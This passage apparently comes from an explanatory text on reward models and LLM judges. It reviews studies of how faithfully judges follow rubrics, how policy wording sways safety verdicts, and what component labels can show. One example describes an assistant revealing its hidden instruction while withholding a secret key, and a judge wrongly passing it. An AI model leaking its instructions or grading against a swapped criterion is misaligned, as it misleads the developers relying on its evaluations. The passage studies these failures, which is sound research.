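Conversely, a model can write down a consideration that has little effect on its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models listed the evidence for and against a claim before judging it, and could give a neutral verdict. When a model wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, it had usually just listed the opposing evidence.

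### Following a rubric

Developers can also write the criteria themselves and put them in the prompt as a rubric, such as a list of requirements for a good answer. The model checks the response against the rubric, and the results become the score. The rubric only describes what the developer asked the model to measure, so we need to test whether the model follows it.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion in rubrics for medical conversations without changing the response. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. When they kept the rubric and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of cases.

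These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Reversing a criterion doesn't always change the correct verdict. If "recommends the medicine" becomes "advises against the medicine", a response that does neither should fail both criteria. The judge was also a small, quite old model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Newer models do much better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 rubric items that people had checked by hand. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50. It is the average of a model's accuracy on items the output satisfied and its accuracy on items the output didn't satisfy.

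| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for each task | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous items, so the models may do worse on ordinary rubrics. One of their examples shows how a judge can replace the stated criterion with a related one. The rubric required an AI assistant to avoid revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a secret key but disclosed the hidden instruction not to share it. The judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret.

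A rubric's wording can affect verdicts, as well as its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), researchers replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, and at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. But verdicts also changed when they reworded a policy without meaning to alter its standards. Putting the conditions for "safe" first made three of the models more likely to give that verdict.

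Different models can also apply the same rubric differently. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek models tended to pass responses that should have failed, while Claude models tended to fail responses that should have passed. What a rubric-based score measures therefore depends on both the rubric and the model. A developer can change what such a reward model measures by editing the rubric, without changing its weights, which makes it harder to say what the model represents in general.

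### What a name can settle

Each kind of name makes a different claim, so different evidence would show it to be wrong.

| Name | Where it comes from | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM label | Ratings by people or AI systems | The component doesn't predict those ratings |
| Concept in a bottleneck | GPT-4o's comparisons | The concept value doesn't match those comparisons |
| SARM feature name | GPT-4o's reading of example passages | Other kinds of text also activate the feature |
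| Written reason | The reward model's own output | Changing what the reason mentions doesn't affect the verdict |
| Rubric item | The developer's prompt | The verdict doesn't depend on whether the response meets the requirement |

A label can settle what a developer intended a component to measure, which is often unclear for an ordinary reward model. Suppose a component labelled "correctness" gives a high score to the answer about the imaginary autumn hormone. On Shea's account, the score is an error if the component's function comes from its design, but correct if its function comes from learning and the raters would also have been fooled. The label doesn't settle which of these functions determines the component's content.

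If a generative reward model writes "this answer is accurate" of the answer about the autumn hormone, that sentence is false, because its words have a public meaning that doesn't depend on how the network was trained. But the sentence doesn't show that the internal state behind the verdict represented accuracy. That state might have tracked the answer's length or confident tone, and the model might have written the same sentence either way.
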